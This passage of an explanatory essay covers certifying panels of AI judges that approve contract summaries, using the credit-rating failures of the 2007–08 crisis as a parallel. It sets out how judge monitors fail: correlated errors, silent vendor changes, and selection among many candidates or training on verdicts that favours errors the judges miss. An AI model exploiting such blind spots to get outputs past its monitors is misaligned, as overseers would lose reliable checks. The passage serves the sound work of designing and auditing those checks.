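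Customers can see from the entry on the known blind spot when failures are likely to arrive together. If amended contracts became three times as common and nothing else changed, the bad share would rise to about 0.55%, above the limit. The adjustment for customers doesn't cover this, because a change in the law could lead many customers to amend their contracts in the same month. The certificate excludes construction contracts because the panel passed 9 of 120 bad summaries of them in a separate test, a rate that would make the bad share about 0.9%.

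A developer could replace all of this with the sentence "nine judges agreed". That would be true of every summary the panel passed, including the 24 bad ones, but it omits the error rate and everything a customer would need to estimate it, such as the kind of contract, the model versions and the dates. It would also be true in each of the cases below. These cases assume that each judge passes 10% of bad summaries, one summary in ten is bad, and the panel passes 90% of good ones, unless otherwise noted in the table.

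| Case in which "nine judges agreed" | Bad share of what passes |
|---|---|
| The nine judges err independently | Almost zero |
| The panel in the certificate | 0.25% |
| The same panel with construction contracts | 0.9% |
| Nine copies of one judge that always give the same verdict | 1.2% |
| The panel in the certificate, choosing among 16 summaries of each contract | 3.0% |

The last figure holds if the generator fails on the same tenth of contracts every time, each bad summary has an independent 2% chance of fooling the panel, and the panel passes at least one summary of each remaining contract.

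A good grade can also stop people from looking further. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that even a multibillion-dollar holding of highly rated mortgage debt would "not in any way have excited my attention".

### How the agencies corrected their ratings

Senate investigators concluded that Moody's and Standard & Poor's kept giving mortgage securities top ratings for months after the housing market began to collapse (Insurance Journal, 2011). The agencies began mass downgrades in July 2007, and the investigators thought these were perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the crisis. That year, Moody's downgraded 31% of the asset-backed CDO tranches it had rated and 14% of those it had first rated AAA, according to Coval and colleagues.

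The corrections came in stages. National Mortgage News described an early round in which Moody's downgraded $33.4 billion of subprime-backed securities issued in 2006. In the same announcement, Moody's affirmed the top rating on another $258.6 billion and predicted that ratings would be steadier from then on, but said this depended on house prices.

The main wave of downgrades of AAA subprime securities came in early 2008. Wojtowicz notes that by then an index of such securities had traded below 70% of face value for several months. Benmelech and Dlugosz count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them rated AAA.

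Wojtowicz also cites totals from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Moody's eventually downgraded almost 85% of the mortgage-backed tranches it had first rated AAA, but only about 10% of AAA tranches lost principal. A downgrade means the risk of loss has risen, so many downgraded securities can still pay in full. But investors who had to sell, or who had borrowed against the securities, could lose money long before any default.

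Part of the delay was deliberate. Agencies try to keep ratings stable through economic cycles, so they hesitate to react to problems that may be temporary. The way they rated CDOs probably added to the delay. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's relied almost entirely on its existing ratings of the mortgage securities in a CDO and never examined the mortgages themselves. Missed payments therefore had to change the securities' ratings before they could affect the CDO's rating. The equivalent mistake with AI judges would be to monitor their scores or agreement rate and never check the outputs being judged.

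Griffin and Tang found that the agency they studied began applying its published AAA standard to new CDOs in about April 2007, but kept using its earlier, looser standard in follow-up reports on older CDOs until at least September 2008, when the data end. For about 18 months, two AAA tranches could therefore have met different limits on the probability of default. Griffin and Tang found no public notice of the change.

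The developer of a panel can avoid this by dating every standard and reassessing all current certificates when a standard changes. The contract certificate's short life also limits how long an old standard can stay in use.

### Changes that end the certificate

A certificate applies to a particular panel, generator and population. The table lists changes that should end it immediately, even if nobody has yet found an error.

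| Change | Why the old estimate no longer applies | Work needed for a new certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a judge | Its errors may overlap with the other judges' errors in a new way | Run it on the stored outputs, whose labels are still valid, and recount the joint failures |
| New generator | It may make errors that are harder to detect | Label a fresh sample of its outputs |
| More candidates per task, or training on the judges' verdicts | Selection favours errors that the judges miss | Label outputs after selection or training |
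| New domain, language or type of customer | A blind spot may be much more common there | Measure the new group separately |
| New rubric with a different definition of bad | Some labels are now wrong | Relabel the outputs and rerun the judges |
| New prompt or reference documents for the judges | Verdicts may change | Rerun the judges on the stored outputs |

Replacing a judge costs much less than replacing the generator, because the human labels, the expensive part of the record, don't depend on the judge. However, a developer who used the stored outputs to choose among several replacement judges needs different outputs to certify the new panel.

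A vendor can also change a judge without changing its name. To detect this, the developer can rerun every judge on the same 200 outputs each week. If a judge normally changes its verdict on four of them, the chance that it changes ten or more in a given week is under 1%. With nine judges, an alarm set at ten changes would still go off falsely three or four times a year, so the developer should first run the judge again.

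Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the list. American International Group (AIG), an insurer, guaranteed senior CDO tranches, and buyers valued the guarantees because AIG was rated AAA. It lost that rating in 2005 after auditors discovered it had manipulated its earnings. Maurice Greenberg, the chief executive whom the board forced out, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the logical response would have been to reduce or leave the business. AIG instead guaranteed billions of dollars more of these tranches that year.

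### How many failures should trigger withdrawal

The contract panel passes about 10,000 summaries a week. The developer draws 500 of these at random for lawyers to review, because customer complaints mainly reveal the errors that customers can see. The lawyers may review extra summaries from new customers or unusual contracts, but those don't count towards the withdrawal threshold because they would distort the error rate.

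Approval must be unanimous, so every bad summary the lawyers find is a joint failure. In 2,000 summaries, or four weeks of review, they should find about five if the share of bad summaries is still 0.25%, ten if it has reached the 0.5% limit, and 20 if it has risen to 1%. The table shows how likely each threshold is to end the certificate.

| Bad summaries that trigger withdrawal | Bad share still 0.25% | Bad share at the 0.5% limit | Bad share risen to 1% |
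|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 54% | 99.5% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 30% | 98% |
| 16 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 84% |

A threshold of 16 is too lenient. It would let a developer be 95% sure that the guarantee is false before withdrawing it, but customers rely on the certificate as evidence that the rate is low, and 12 failures already undermine that evidence. A threshold of ten would catch more problems but would cause at least one needless withdrawal in about a third of years, compared with 7% of years for a threshold of 12.

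Four weeks of review can easily miss a slow deterioration. The second threshold, 25 bad summaries in twelve weeks, has an 84% chance of catching a bad share that stays at 0.5%. If the share is still 0.25%, the chance of a needless withdrawal is about 1%. Checking the running totals every week catches problems sooner but causes somewhat more false alarms than these figures imply.

Early failures deserve extra attention. In Wojtowicz's model, if one bond in a new CDO defaults after a month, the estimated ten-year default probability of every other bond rises from 10% to 16%. A first default after about a year hardly changes the estimate, because one default is already expected by then.

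The same reasoning applies to a new certificate. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that some unnoticed change has raised the panel's bad share to 2%, and otherwise expects a share of 0.25%. If the first 20 summaries reviewed include a bad one, that chance rises to 43%. One failure is far below the threshold, but it justifies reviewing several hundred more summaries that week.

The thresholds assume that failures are unrelated. Twelve bad summaries of the same template may reveal only one fault, and the panel may be as reliable as before on everything else. The developer should then at least stop passing summaries of that template. A reasonable rule for the contract panel would be to send a whole class of contracts to human review once three failures share a cause, even if the total is below 12.

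Even with a good threshold, detection takes time. If the bad share jumps to 1%, the four-week total should reach 12 after about two weeks. By then the panel will have passed about 200 bad summaries, and it will pass more while the lawyers finish their reviews. The developer should therefore store every passed output with its date and model versions, so that withdrawal can also cover outputs customers already have. If amended contracts caused the failures and account for 6% of the summaries, the lawyers would need to recheck about 1,200 summaries from those two weeks instead of 20,000.

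Withdrawing a certificate can harm customers who have no alternative. AIG's guarantees required it to hand over collateral when the guaranteed securities lost value or agencies cut its own rating, so it had to find cash before the securities defaulted. A customer who automatically acts on every summary the panel passes may likewise have to stop work when the certificate ends. If many companies use the same panel, they will all need human reviewers in the same week. The developer should agree with each customer in advance which summaries people will check first and which can wait. Without such a plan, both sides will have a reason to delay a withdrawal that the evidence already supports.
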